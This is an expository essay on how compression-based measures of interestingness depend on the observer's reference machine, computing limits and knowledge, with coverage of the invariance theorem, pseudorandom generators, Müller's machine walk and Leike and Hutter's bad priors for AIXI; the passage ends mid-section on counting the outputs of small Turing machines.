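# How compression-based interestingness depends on the observer: reference machines, computing limits and pseudorandom data

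## Compression, interestingness and the three ways an observer enters

Compression-based interestingness is a family of formal definitions that measure how interesting data is to an observer by how many fewer bits the observer needs to store it after learning something about it. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on the idea since 1990, mainly as a way to build curious machines. A program rewarded for each bit it learns to save has an incentive to look for patterns it has not yet learned. In *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, he also uses the idea to explain why people enjoy music, jokes and physics.

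The number of bits needed to describe data depends on who describes it. A file of digits may look like noise to one person, while another who knows the formula behind it can describe it in a single line. Some computer-generated data look like noise unless the observer knows a short secret number, which makes them trivial to describe. A definition of interestingness based on compression therefore gives different answers for different observers, which raises the question of how much the answer depends on the data itself.

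### Programs and shortest descriptions

Any digital file is a string of zeros and ones. Its description length, for a given observer, is the number of bits the observer needs to store to recover the string exactly. The observer can store either a plain copy or a program, which is a list of instructions for producing the string. Comparing program lengths makes sense only on a fixed machine. Theorists use a universal machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can imitate any other computer when given a description of it. The chosen universal machine is called the reference machine, and in practice choosing it amounts to choosing a programming language.

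The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine and then halts, no matter how long that takes. In symbols, K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is the reference machine and |p| is the length of p in bits. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the mid-1960s.

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, contrasts two strings. One is "01" repeated a million times, which makes two million bits. An instruction to print "01" a million times takes about 24 characters, or under 200 bits at eight bits a character. The other string has no pattern, like a typical record of two million fair coin tosses. No program that prints such a record is noticeably shorter than the word "print" followed by the record itself, so its complexity is about two million bits. Probability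 theory alone does not distinguish the two strings, because a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

The claim about coin tosses follows from counting programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ − 1 programs with fewer than n − c bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program that saves more than c bits. Fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits, and fewer than one in a million by more than twenty. The argument depends only on the number of short programs, so most strings are incompressible on every machine, although which strings are compressible depends on the machine.

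No algorithm computes K(x) for every x, so none can find the shortest program for every string. Bédard proves this by contradiction. Suppose some program did compute K. A second program could then go through all strings in order, compute K for each, and output the first string whose complexity exceeds one million bits. This second program needs perhaps ten thousand bits of fixed instructions, plus about forty bits to encode the number one million. It would therefore describe, in roughly ten thousand bits, a string that has no description under a million bits, which is impossible. An observer can discover that a string is compressible by finding a short program for it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

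### Beauty, and the change in beauty

Let D be some data, and let O(t) stand for the state of observer O at time t, meaning what it knows and how it compresses. Schmidhuber writes B(D,O(t)) for the subjective beauty, or simplicity, of D, and sets it equal to minus the number of bits that the observer in that state needs to encode D. The fewer the bits, the higher the beauty. Interestingness is the change from one time step to the next:

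I(D,O(t)) = B(D,O(t)) − B(D,O(t−1)).

Both terms concern the same data, and only the observer has changed in between. (The minus sign in B is missing from an earlier text. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, makes beauty proportional to the number of bits, which taken literally would turn a screen of static into the most beautiful of pictures. His examples there show that he meant the reverse: a face close to the observer's stored prototype is cheaper to encode and, he argues, more beautiful.)

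For example, a 1,000-bit string might consist of ten copies of a 100-bit block generated by coin tosses. An observer that sees no pattern stores all 1,000 bits. Once it notices the repetition, it stores only the block and an instruction to write it ten times, which takes, say, 100 bits plus 20. B rises from −1,000 to −120, so the string scores 880 at that step. At the next step the observer finds nothing more, and the string scores zero.

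| Data and observer | Bits at t = 0 | Bits at t = 1 | Bits at t = 2 | I at t = 1 | I at t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated block, pattern new to the observer | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | 880 | 0 |
| Repeated block, pattern already familiar | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The familiar pattern is as beautiful as anything in the table but never interesting, and the coin tosses are neither beautiful nor interesting. Schmidhuber's own two boring examples are an agent that always stays in the dark, whose visual history soon compresses to almost nothing, and an agent in front of a screen full of white noise, whose history never compresses. In both cases, the number of bits does not change.

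Some simpler measures of curiosity reward an agent for its prediction error. Such an agent gets the most reward from watching static, because static never becomes predictable. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) discusses this as the "Noisy TV" problem. Compression progress avoids it by rewarding only the reduction in bits.

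However, noise can score above zero for an observer that starts with a mistaken belief about it. Suppose an observer believes that a coin lands heads nine times in ten and chooses a matching code, which uses about 0.15 bits for a head and 3.32 bits for a tail. On 1,000 fair tosses, this code uses about 1,737 bits. Once the observer learns that the coin is fair, it needs only 1,000 bits, so it has made about 737 bits of progress on pure noise. This saving happens only once and comes entirely from correcting the observer's initial mistake. An observer that can also store the data literally, using one extra bit to signal that choice, would need at most 1,001 bits from the start and could therefore save at most one.

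In a working agent, D is the agent's whole history of actions and observations, and a new observation can help the agent store old ones in fewer bits. Schmidhuber's favourite example is Newton's law of gravity, a short piece of code that shortens the records of a great many falling objects at once. He calls an unusually large reduction of this kind a discovery. Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe three possibilities when a new object joins a history that the agent has already compressed. The object may be random relative to the history, in which case it adds bits and the agent learns nothing from it. It may have a regularity of its own, which saves bits on that object only. Or it may share structure with the history, so that one makes the other shorter to describe, and this shared structure is what they mean by interesting in context. They count the bits of the agent's model along with the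 bits of the data that the model leaves unexplained. Otherwise an agent could copy the data into its model and claim to have compressed them to nothing.

### Language, computing and knowledge

Schmidhuber always meant interestingness to depend on the observer as well as the data. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, argues that an objective theory of good art has to take the observer as a parameter. His example is Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music, which tends to appeal more to listeners with some education in its rules. In the formula, the symbol O(t) stands for everything about the observer. The observer can change the number of bits in three ways: through the language in which it writes descriptions, the computing power available to it, and what it already knows and how it learns.

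A string that one programming language produces with a single command may take a page of code in another. For any two standard universal machines, the lengths of the shortest programs for a string differ by at most a constant that depends on the machines and not on the string, though this constant can be large compared with the length of a short string. People have description languages too, and Schmidhuber notes that mathematicians find beauty in a proof that is short in the formal language they happen to use.

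Computing limits matter because a short description may take impossibly long to unpack. In another of Bédard's examples, Alice wants to send Bob the first ten billion digits of π. Coding each digit in four bits would take forty billion bits. She could instead send one line with the formula 4(1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − 1/7 + …) and the number of digits, which is a superb compression as measured by K. But after N terms the sum is still off by roughly 1/N, so Bob would never finish computing the digits by plain addition, because the number of terms he needs is itself about ten billion digits long. Alice would do better to send a somewhat longer program that uses a faster formula.

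Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x), shows this trade-off. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. For small t it is close to the length of x, because printing a stored copy is the fastest way to produce a string. As t grows, it falls in steps towards K(x). Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat each drop as a breakthrough that becomes available at a given level of effort. K^t leaves out the time a real observer needs to find the program, which is often longer than the time needed to run it.

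Conditional complexity, K(x|y), measures the effect of prior knowledge. It is the length of the shortest program that produces x on a machine that is also given y. Knowing y can increase this length by at most a constant, because the program can ignore y, and can reduce it to almost nothing, because y may be x itself. The learning method turns knowledge and computing into progress. Two observers with the same memory and hardware may try patterns in a different order, and one that checks for repetition early will find the ten identical blocks while the other is still testing for symmetry. The two observers then make the 880 bits of progress at different times, or one of them never does.

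An observer's language, knowledge and computing power are not sharply separate. A language with a built-in command for π does the same job as a plain language used by someone who remembers the formula, and a stored table of digits can replace hours of computing. Still, an observer can have the information needed for a prediction but lack the computing power to use it. Goldreich (2008) illustrates this with a thought experiment in *Pseudorandom Generators*. Alice tosses a fair coin, which behaves the same way in every case, and Bob guesses the outcome before it lands. If he guesses before the toss, he is right half the time. If he guesses while the coin is spinning, its motion already determines the outcome, but he has no accurate information about the motion and is still right half the time. Instruments that record the motion precisely don't help him if he cannot work through the measurements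 before the coin lands. He can hope to beat chance only if a powerful computer solves the equations for him in time.

Now suppose Bob had no limits. When any observer's scores on fixed data are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the lifetime total is the number of bits the observer needed at the start minus the number it needs at the end. The final number cannot be lower than K(D) on the observer's machine. An observer that already holds the shortest program for D has therefore reached the maximum, B = −K(D), and no later step can score above zero. More data would not help if the observer also held the shortest program for the longer history as soon as the history grew. It would never have a worse description to improve on, so it would find neither physics nor the digits of π interesting.

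No ordinary computer could be this observer. K is uncomputable, so even a machine with unlimited time can only keep trying programs and save the shortest one that has worked so far, with no general way to tell whether a shorter one exists. The ideal case still shows that, on this definition, only observers that fall short of it can find anything interesting. In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber assumes an observer that is "self-improving, but computationally limited".

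### Data that look random without the key

The gap between a limited observer and an ideal one is widest for pseudorandom data. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program G that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long output that no efficient test can tell from random bits. "Efficient" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

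A test, in this setting, is any efficient program D that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1. (This D has nothing to do with the data D above.) Run it on the generator's outputs for random seeds of k bits and note how often it answers 1. Then run it on truly random strings of the same length ℓ(k). Goldreich's definition requires that for every such test, every positive polynomial p and all sufficiently large k,

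|Pr[D(G(U_k)) = 1] − Pr[D(U_ℓ(k)) = 1]| < 1/p(k),

where U_k is a uniformly random string of k bits. The two rates may differ, but by an amount that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial.

A generator that expands a 128-bit seed into a million bits can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length. Each output has a very short description, the seed plus the generator's code, and an observer who learns the seed can store the string that way. Levin points out in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that such a string therefore cannot be random in Kolmogorov's sense, but that checking this takes an unrealistic amount of time, for instance by searching exhaustively for the seed. At a trillion seeds a second, trying all 2¹²⁸ would take about 10¹⁹ years.

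An equivalent definition, closer to compression, is that a generator is pseudorandom exactly when no efficient program that reads the first part of its output can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) credits this result to Yao in 1982. One direction is easy, because a successful predictor can be used as a test by checking whether its guesses are right more than half the time. For the other direction, Goldreich uses mixed strings, which begin with i bits of generator output and continue with coin tosses. When i is zero the string is all coin tosses, and when i is at its maximum it is all generator output. If a test can distinguish these two extremes, it must also distinguish some pair of mixtures with consecutive values of i, which differ only in the source of a single bit. A test that can detect the source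 of that bit can be used to predict it.

An observer that can predict data can also compress it by giving shorter codes to the bits it expects. Even a predictor that is right 51 per cent of the time would save almost 300 bits in a million. An observer that compresses by efficient prediction but lacks the seed can expect no worthwhile saving on the output of a good pseudorandom generator, so the output scores like the coin tosses in the table.

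Many programs called random number generators do not meet this standard. Goldreich warns that typical ones have at best passed specific statistical tests, which does not guarantee that they will pass others.

Generators that do meet it must rely on a computation that is hard to reverse. A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to invert on average. Given f(x) for a random x, any efficient program has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. A standard candidate raises a number a to the power x and keeps the remainder after division by b. Computing the remainder from x is quick, but nobody has published an efficient method for recovering x from the remainder on an ordinary computer when the numbers are large and well chosen.

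Blum and Micali showed in 1982 how to build a generator from such a function. In Goldreich's presentation, f is one-to-one and preserves length, and it comes with a hard-core bit b(x), which is easy to compute from x but infeasible to guess from f(x) with better than even odds. The generator starts from the seed s and outputs b(s), then b(f(s)), then b(f(f(s))), and so on. This works because anyone who could predict the next bit when reading the output from last to first would be guessing b(x) from bits that can be computed from f(x), which the hard-core property rules out.

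Ciphers and hash functions are related to pseudorandom generators. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a message into a ciphertext and back. Kalai (2025), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, calls an encryption scheme computationally secure if, for any two messages, no efficient adversary who sees one of them encrypted can do noticeably better than guess which it is. A generator can serve as a simple cipher, with the seed as the key. The sender flips each bit of the message wherever the generator's output has a 1. A cipher can also serve as a generator. Finzi and colleagues describe how the numerical software library Jax makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a cipher called Threefish, with the key as the seed. A cryptographic hash function uses no key. It turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length, and its designers aim to make it infeasible to recover an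 input from an output or to find two inputs with the same output.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if one-way functions do, and Katz and Lindell show that the same holds for all non-trivial cryptography with a shared secret key, but the existence of one-way functions is a conjecture. Proving it would settle P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science, by showing that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. Decades of failed attempts to break the best candidates support the conjecture. If it is false, then for every efficient generator, some efficient program can recover a working seed from the output with more than negligible probability for infinitely many seed lengths.

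## A million coin tosses with a one-bit program: the choice of reference machine

An observer's language is easier to study alone than its computing power or knowledge, because a theorist can swap one reference machine for another and change nothing else. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller gives an example of how much the swap can matter.

Suppose we toss a fair coin a million times and record the results as a string s. Let U be an ordinary universal machine with a simple design. The shortest program for s on U is almost certainly about a million bits long. (If it is much shorter, Müller tells the reader to toss the coin again.) A second machine, U_bad, prints s and halts when given the one-bit program 0. When given a program that begins with 1, it ignores the 1 and runs the rest exactly as U would. U_bad is also universal, since it can run any program for U with one extra bit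 added at the start. But the complexity of s is only one bit on U_bad, compared with about a million on U.

The program for s is one bit long because the builder of U_bad put all million bits of s into the machine, not because anyone found a pattern in s. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the program. Every other string needs a program exactly one bit longer on U_bad than on U. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that the trick works for any string, however complex. It also works for several strings at once. For example, a machine could reserve the programs that begin with 0 for a list of 1,024 strings, each of which would then have an eleven-bit program. The counting argument for incompressible strings limits how long such a list can be, but the builder can put any strings on it.

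Under Schmidhuber's formula, how interesting s is depends on the reference machine. An observer that uses U stores s as a million bits and never finds a shorter description, so s is uninteresting to it. An observer that uses U_bad might start with the same literal copy, later try the program 0, and save almost a million bits in one step, which would make s very interesting to it.

### The invariance theorem

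The invariance theorem, which is as old as Kolmogorov complexity itself, limits how far two universal machines can disagree. Let U and V be universal machines. Because U can imitate V, some string i serves as an interpreter: given i followed by any program q, U prints whatever V prints given q alone. Now let q be the shortest program for x on V. Then i followed by q is a program for x on U, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |i|.

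V also has an interpreter j for U, so by the same argument K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |j|. If c is the larger of |i| and |j|, then |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

No single constant holds for all pairs of machines, because one can build a machine like U_bad around a string of any length. U_bad needs only one extra bit to run U's programs, but an interpreter for U_bad on U has to contain s, so c is about a million bits for this pair. The theorem is therefore consistent with the disagreement about s that Müller describes. For a string of a trillion bits, the same constant would be one millionth of the string's length.

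The proof assumes that U can run V's programs unchanged once the interpreter is placed before them. Some machines are universal only in the weaker sense that they can compute everything other machines can. Bédard mentions one that accepts a program only as a row of ones, whose length is the program's number in a list. A 20-bit program becomes a row of more than a million ones, and no constant bounds how much longer this machine's programs are than those of other machines. From here on, "universal" refers only to machines that meet the proof's assumption.

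The constant also depends on how U's input specifies V. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, prove the theorem with a machine that finds V by its number in a list of all machines. The input gives that number as a row of that many zeros followed by a 1, so if V is number 1,000,000, the interpreter is 1,000,001 bits long. Bédard's universal machine uses a more compact code for the number, which shortens the interpreter to 39 bits.

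### Large gains and small ones

Compression progress is a difference between two description lengths, so a change of machine affects it twice. Take the ideal case, in which the observer always has the shortest program given what it knows. Suppose it knows y before learning and z afterwards. Its gain on the data x, measured on U, is

G_U = K_U(x|y) − K_U(x|z).

The invariance theorem holds for conditional complexity too. So K_U(x|y) is at most |i| bits above K_V(x|y) and at most |j| bits below it, and the same is true with z in place of y. In the worst case the two errors point in opposite directions and add up, which gives

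|G_U − G_V| ≤ |i| + |j| ≤ 2c.

Suppose both interpreters are 500 bits long. A gain of a million bits on one machine is then between 999,000 and 1,001,000 bits on the other. The 880-bit gain from the repeated block could be as much as 1,880 bits on the other machine, or it could vanish.

An agent that uses interestingness to decide where to look has to compare gains on different objects. Each gain can shift by 1,000 bits in this example, so the order of two objects is certain to stay the same when the machine changes only if their gains differ by more than 2,000 bits, or 4c in general. Newton's law of gravity would easily pass this test once the records of falling objects were long enough, but the gains from two short melodies might be too close.

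All this concerns shortest programs. A real compressor has to find its own description of the data, and its file format usually cannot include an interpreter. Bédard calculates that a block code needs more than 33 billion bits for the first ten billion digits of π, however large the blocks. A compressor that recognised π could store the one-line formula instead. For twenty billion digits, the block code needs twice as many bits, while the formula is hardly any longer. The difference between the two compressed lengths therefore grows with the string, and no constant bounds it.

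Two observers that use different universal machines can need very different amounts of search to find a short program for the same data. Suppose V has a 40-bit program for x. An observer that tries V's programs in order of length finds it after about 2⁴⁰ candidates, roughly a trillion. On U, with a 500-bit interpreter for V, the theorem guarantees only a 540-bit program, and a blind search might have to go through 2⁵⁴⁰ candidates to reach it. Adding a constant to the program's length multiplies the search by a constant factor, which here could be 2⁵⁰⁰. An observer that already had the interpreter could avoid the extra search by putting it in front of every candidate, but it would then in effect be using V as its language.

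Schmidhuber's I(D,O(t)) is a difference between description lengths that the observer has achieved. The invariance theorem applies only to the shortest possible length, which the observer may never approach, so it doesn't limit how much I changes when the observer changes its language.

### A limit on running time

Imitation takes time as well as bits. Suppose that U needs at most f(t) steps to imitate t steps of V. Let K_U^t(x) be the time-bounded complexity of x on U, and write T for f(t). The interpreter followed by V's program still prints x, but it may need T steps to do so, which gives the time-bounded form of the theorem:

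K_U^T(x) ≤ K_V^t(x) + |i|, where T = f(t).

The inequality can fail when both machines have the same time limit. Suppose V has a fast built-in instruction for some long calculation, and U has to do the calculation step by step. At a limit of t steps, V may print a million-bit result from a short program while U can only print a stored copy. The two complexities then differ by almost the whole length of the string. U can also use a short program only when its limit is high enough for the slower calculation.

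A gain from extra computing time does carry over to another machine, but its size and timing are less certain there. Suppose that each machine takes 100 steps to imitate one step of the other, and that the shortest available program for x on V shrinks by G bits when the limit rises from a million steps to a billion. Then the shortest available program on U shrinks by at least G − |i| − |j| bits when the limit rises from ten thousand steps to a hundred billion. At ten thousand steps, U cannot have a program more than |j| bits shorter than V's best at a million steps, because V could imitate that program within a million steps. At a hundred billion steps, U can imitate V's best program at a billion. The theorem doesn't determine where in U's wider range the drop comes, so an observer on U with a fixed limit inside that range might see all of the drop or none.

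Levin complexity, Kt(x), is less sensitive to the slowdown when one machine imitates another. It is the smallest value, over all programs that print x, of the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. A slowdown by a factor of 100 adds less than seven bits, so the Levin complexities of x on U and V differ by at most c + 7. But Levin complexity doesn't reveal U_bad as unnatural. U_bad can print s from a one-bit program in about a million steps, and the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so the Levin complexity of s on U_bad is only about 21 bits.

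### A random walk over machines

Most people would say that a million bits is a better answer for s than one bit. Müller looked for a mathematical reason for this preference. He noticed that U_bad needs one bit to simulate U, while U needs about a million to simulate U_bad. If unnatural machines are generally hard to simulate, one could weight each universal machine by how easily other machines simulate it, then average over all of them.

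He wanted to average algorithmic probability, the chance that a machine prints s when its program is chosen by coin tosses. This chance is close to 2^(−1,000,000) on U and above one half on U_bad. Its negative base-2 logarithm equals the Kolmogorov complexity of s up to a constant, so an average that favoured U over U_bad would also give a complexity not tied to any particular machine.

To find the weights, Müller uses a random walk in which each machine simulates the next. Fixing the first bit of a machine U's input as 0 or 1 defines two successors, each of which does what U would do with the rest of the input. If U is universal, at least one successor is too. The walk moves to a universal successor, chosen by a coin toss if both are universal. From U_bad, the walk goes straight to U, because once U_bad reads a 0, it can only print s. For the walk to return from U to U_bad, a run of randomly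 chosen input bits has to supply all of s. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, wherever it started, those shares, called a stationary distribution, would be the weights.

Müller proves in his Theorem 3.13 that the walk never settles down. He constructs a machine M₁ that cuts its input into blocks of one bit, two bits, three bits and so on. If M₁ finds a block of all zeros, it runs the rest of the input on an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it prints a 1 for each complete block. M₁ is universal because a single 0 at the start passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine. After a 1, M₁ becomes M₂, which checks whether the next two bits are both 0. Any block other than 00 turns M₂ into M₃. The walk passes from Mᵢ to Mᵢ₊₁ with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ, so the chance that it continues along the chain forever is ½ × ¾ × ⅞ × …, or about 0.289.

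A walk that starts at M₁ thus has at least a 28 per cent chance of never returning. Because every universal machine can reach every other, this is enough to make the long-run share of each machine zero, so the shares cannot add up to one. Müller likens the construction to a computer virus, because each machine in the chain mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself. The machines also become steadily less natural. M₅₀, for example, runs an ordinary program only after reading at least fifty zeros in a row.

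Some smaller families of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, the designer picks a universal machine U and a short reset word, and admits only machines that switch to U whenever the word appears in their input. The distribution exists because the walk keeps returning to the same place. But its weights depend on the choice of U and the reset word. With a two-bit reset word, one machine built directly from U receives at least a quarter of the total weight, so the designer has in effect chosen a reference machine again.

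### Renaming the outputs

Müller bases a wider claim on a second proof, which uses a computable rule σ that renames strings one-to-one, for instance by flipping every bit. Each machine has a renamed version that applies σ to its output. If U becomes V after reading a 0, then the renamed U becomes the renamed V after reading a 0, so the walk over renamed machines has the same pattern of moves. The set of all universal machines already contains the renamed version of each of its members. A stationary distribution on that set would therefore have to give any string s the same probability as σ(s). Suitable renamings can carry any string to infinitely many others, which would all need the same probability. Infinitely many equal positive numbers have an infinite sum, so every string would get probability zero.

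This argument, Theorem 4.7 in the paper, excludes every family of machines that is closed under enough renamings. Theorem 4.8 covers the remaining families. If one of them has a stationary distribution, the renamed family also has one, with the same probabilities assigned to different strings, and the walk provides no basis for choosing between the two families.

Müller illustrates renaming with a box of gas. A physicist who wants the complexity of the gas's exact state must first write the state as a string. One physicist might list the particles' positions and then their velocities, while another might start with the velocities or use a different number format. Any two such codes differ by a computable renaming, and the state's complexity depends on the code. Müller adds that even when the data are strings from the start, somebody has to decide how to read the output off a machine's tape.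 He concludes that no method, including his own, can completely remove the dependence on the machine.

Müller proves this only for his own method, in which the weights come from the imitation walk alone, and offers the wider conclusion as his opinion. Such weights cannot distinguish a machine from its renamed copy, because the walk uses outputs only as labels. A criterion based on something else, such as the number of working parts or the size of the machine's table of rules, would not have this symmetry. It would still require a convention for counting parts or writing tables, so he may well be right that some choice always remains.

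But his argument does not show that the remaining choice has to matter much. If an r-bit program carries out the renaming σ, then the complexity of σ(x) exceeds that of x by at most r bits plus a small constant. A short program can move velocities in front of positions, so the two physicists will nearly agree about any large box of gas. A renaming that swaps s with the string 0 can change complexity far more, because its program has to contain s and is about a million bits long.

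### How far apart reasonable machines are

In a 1965 remark that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could single out one machine "without explicit arbitrariness". But he supposed that complexities on reasonable machines would differ by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands", so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. Even at one bit per character, describing the novel's roughly three million characters would take about three million bits, and a disagreement of 500 bits would be less than 0.02 per cent of that.

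The invariance theorem does not imply Kolmogorov's figure, so whether the figure is right depends on the actual sizes of interpreters. Very small languages give it some support. John Tromp's binary lambda calculus, which he designed to be as bare as possible, has an interpreter for its own programs that is a little over 200 bits long. But an interpreter for a language with a large library of built-in commands would have to include the library, or at least the parts the programs use.

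Rathmanner and Hutter regard machines like U_bad as a philosophical nuisance that arises only in contrived examples. A programmer can define a variable j to hold a long random string and then claim that "print j" is a short description of it. But once the program is translated into assembly language, the instructions that the processor executes, the code contains the whole string. To keep the string out of that code, someone would have to know it beforehand and build it into the hardware, which would not be a natural design.

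Rathmanner and Hutter try to make this precise by calling a machine natural if some agreed reference machine has a short interpreter for it. U_bad fails this test because its interpreter on any ordinary machine contains s. They acknowledge that no agreed reference machine exists and that choosing the most natural one for the role would be circular, but they argue that the exact choice hardly matters so long as it is intuitively natural, because all natural machines give roughly the same complexities. This follows if natural machines have short interpreters for one another, an assumption they take from Hutter's earlier work.

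Rathmanner and Hutter also suggest thinking about codes instead of machines. A universal machine takes a description of another machine and does what that machine would do. Two universal machines that use the same code for these descriptions behave identically, however different they are inside. Choosing a reference machine therefore amounts to choosing a code, and they think it is easier to argue that a code is natural than that a machine is. Müller also finds unavoidable ambiguity in codes, but in those that turn objects into output strings. The two positions are compatible, because people may agree on a sensible code without any theorem that singles it out.

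For an observer that only makes predictions, Rathmanner and Hutter's practical remedy is to put a long record of everything the observer already knows before the new data. The more the observer knows, the less the choice of reference machine affects its next predictions, and the problem is mostly confined to short sequences.

### An agent with a badly chosen machine

The remedy can fail for an observer that also acts. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter devised in 2000. AIXI assigns a weight to every environment that a program could describe, with more weight for those with shorter programs, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Its starting weights, called its prior, depend on the reference machine.

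Prediction alone depends fairly little on the choice of reference machine. When a predictor with such weights guesses a computable sequence bit by bit, the number of mistakes it makes is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. Switching machines therefore changes this bound only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's behaviour has no comparable guarantee.

In one of their constructions, the agent cares only about its first m actions. They build a universal machine on which every program begins with m extra bits, which scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. The agent gives equal weight to every possible scrambling, so it expects the same results whatever it does, and every course of action is therefore optimal.

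Leike and Hutter's other construction uses a machine with what they call a dogmatic prior. The construction starts with any computable rule of behaviour, such as "do nothing". It adds an environment that behaves exactly as the agent would otherwise expect while the agent follows the rule, but gives zero reward forever after the first violation. They call this punishment "hell". They then build a universal machine on which this environment has a very short program, and so a very large weight.

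Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the designer sets a threshold of 0.01. The agent then gives hell a weight of about 0.990 and divides the remaining 0.0099 or so among its ordinary expectations. Its expected reward for breaking the rule is therefore at most about 0.0099, even if it would receive the maximum reward when there is no hell. The agent follows the rule as long as it expects more than 0.01 for doing so. While it obeys, the environments with and without hell produce the same observations, so the weight of hell stays the same no matter how long the agent's history becomes.

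The agent therefore does badly even on simple tasks. If the rule makes it guess only every third bit of a sequence correctly, it follows the rule and scores one third, while random guessing would score about a half. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem, because the threat of future punishment doesn't deter it.

The same constructions undermine a measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments with the same kind of weights. AIXI gets the top score if it uses the same reference machine as the measure, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if it uses a different one. An agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the top if the measure uses a suitable machine.

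Requiring short interpreters might exclude such machines. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the interpreter lengths for their two machines, and the table lists these bounds beside Müller's example. K(U) is the length of the shortest program with which U can imitate itself, and ε is the threshold below which the agent stops obeying.

| Odd machine | Extra bits it needs to run U | Extra bits U needs to run it |
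|---|---|---|
| Müller's U_bad | 1 | About a million |
| Scrambled actions, for a lifetime of m steps | m | K(U) + K(m) + a constant |
| Dogmatic prior, for a rule π and threshold ε | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant |

With a threshold of 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run ordinary programs after only seven extra bits. The interpreter in the other direction is also short if the rule is simple, and few rules are simpler than "do nothing". Even with the limit set at Kolmogorov's hundreds of bits, a test for short interpreters would reject U_bad but might well pass the dogmatic machine. Seven bits are less than one character of text, but they change a probability by a factor of 128, and an agent with little experience relies heavily on its initial probabilities. Leike and Hutter's own objection is that the test merely moves the choice to the machine used to measure the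 interpreters.

They attribute the problem to a lack of exploration. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but it may never take the actions that would correct its other beliefs. Adding a separate exploration mechanism helps. BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore designed in 2013, eventually does as well on average as the best possible behaviour from the situations it reaches, whichever reference machine it uses. To achieve this, it has to take exploratory actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and some may lead into traps it cannot escape.

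## Short sequences and the description language people use

A difference of a few hundred bits in description length hardly matters for a novel, but it makes comparisons between short melodies meaningless. A sequence of sixteen high and low tones takes only sixteen bits to write down, while the interpreter for Tromp's bare binary lambda calculus is more than twelve times as long. Under the invariance theorem, description lengths on two universal machines can differ by the length of such an interpreter, so the theorem cannot settle which of two sixteen-tone melodies is simpler.

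Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, point out that for any two strings of different complexity, someone can construct another universal machine that reverses their order. With short strings, the order can change even between two languages that nobody designed to reverse it, as with ABABABAB and AAAABBBB. One language describes a string as a list of runs, where a run is an unbroken stretch of one symbol, and each run of L symbols adds log₂(1 + L) to the description length. ABABABAB has eight runs of one symbol, so its description length is 8. AAAABBBB has two runs of four, so its description length is 2 × log₂ 5, or about 4.64.

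A second language has instructions for staying on a symbol, changing to the other one, and repeating. Here, ABABABAB is "play a tone and change, eight times", which takes two instructions and one number. AAAABBBB is "play a tone four times and change, twice", which takes the same two instructions but two numbers. The strings score 5 and 6 respectively, so the string that was more complex in the first language is simpler in the second. These scores come from *Impact of Education and Music Training on the Development of Abstract Thinking* (Morfoisse, Becuwe and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well children remember such patterns.

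Delahaye and Zenil hoped to find a ranking that many simple machines share. Several groups of psychologists have instead treated the description language as a property of the observer and tried to measure it.

### Counting what small machines print

Strings with shorter programs tend to have higher algorithmic probability, which Müller tried to average over machines. Zenil, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2016) use this relationship in *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* to estimate complexity from frequencies for strings too short for ordinary compression software.

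Delahaye and Zenil counted the outputs of all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols. A Turing machine moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a table of rules. They ran each machine once on a tape of zeros and once on a tape of ones, each time for a fixed number of steps (30 for three-bit strings). The output was the contents of the cells the machine had visited. The strings 000 and 111 each made up about 44 per cent of the three-bit outputs, and 010 and 101 about 4.6 per cent each. The string 001 made up 0.3 per cent. Taking −log₂ of these frequencies gives about 1.2 bits for 000, 4.4 bits for 010 and 8.4 bits for 001.

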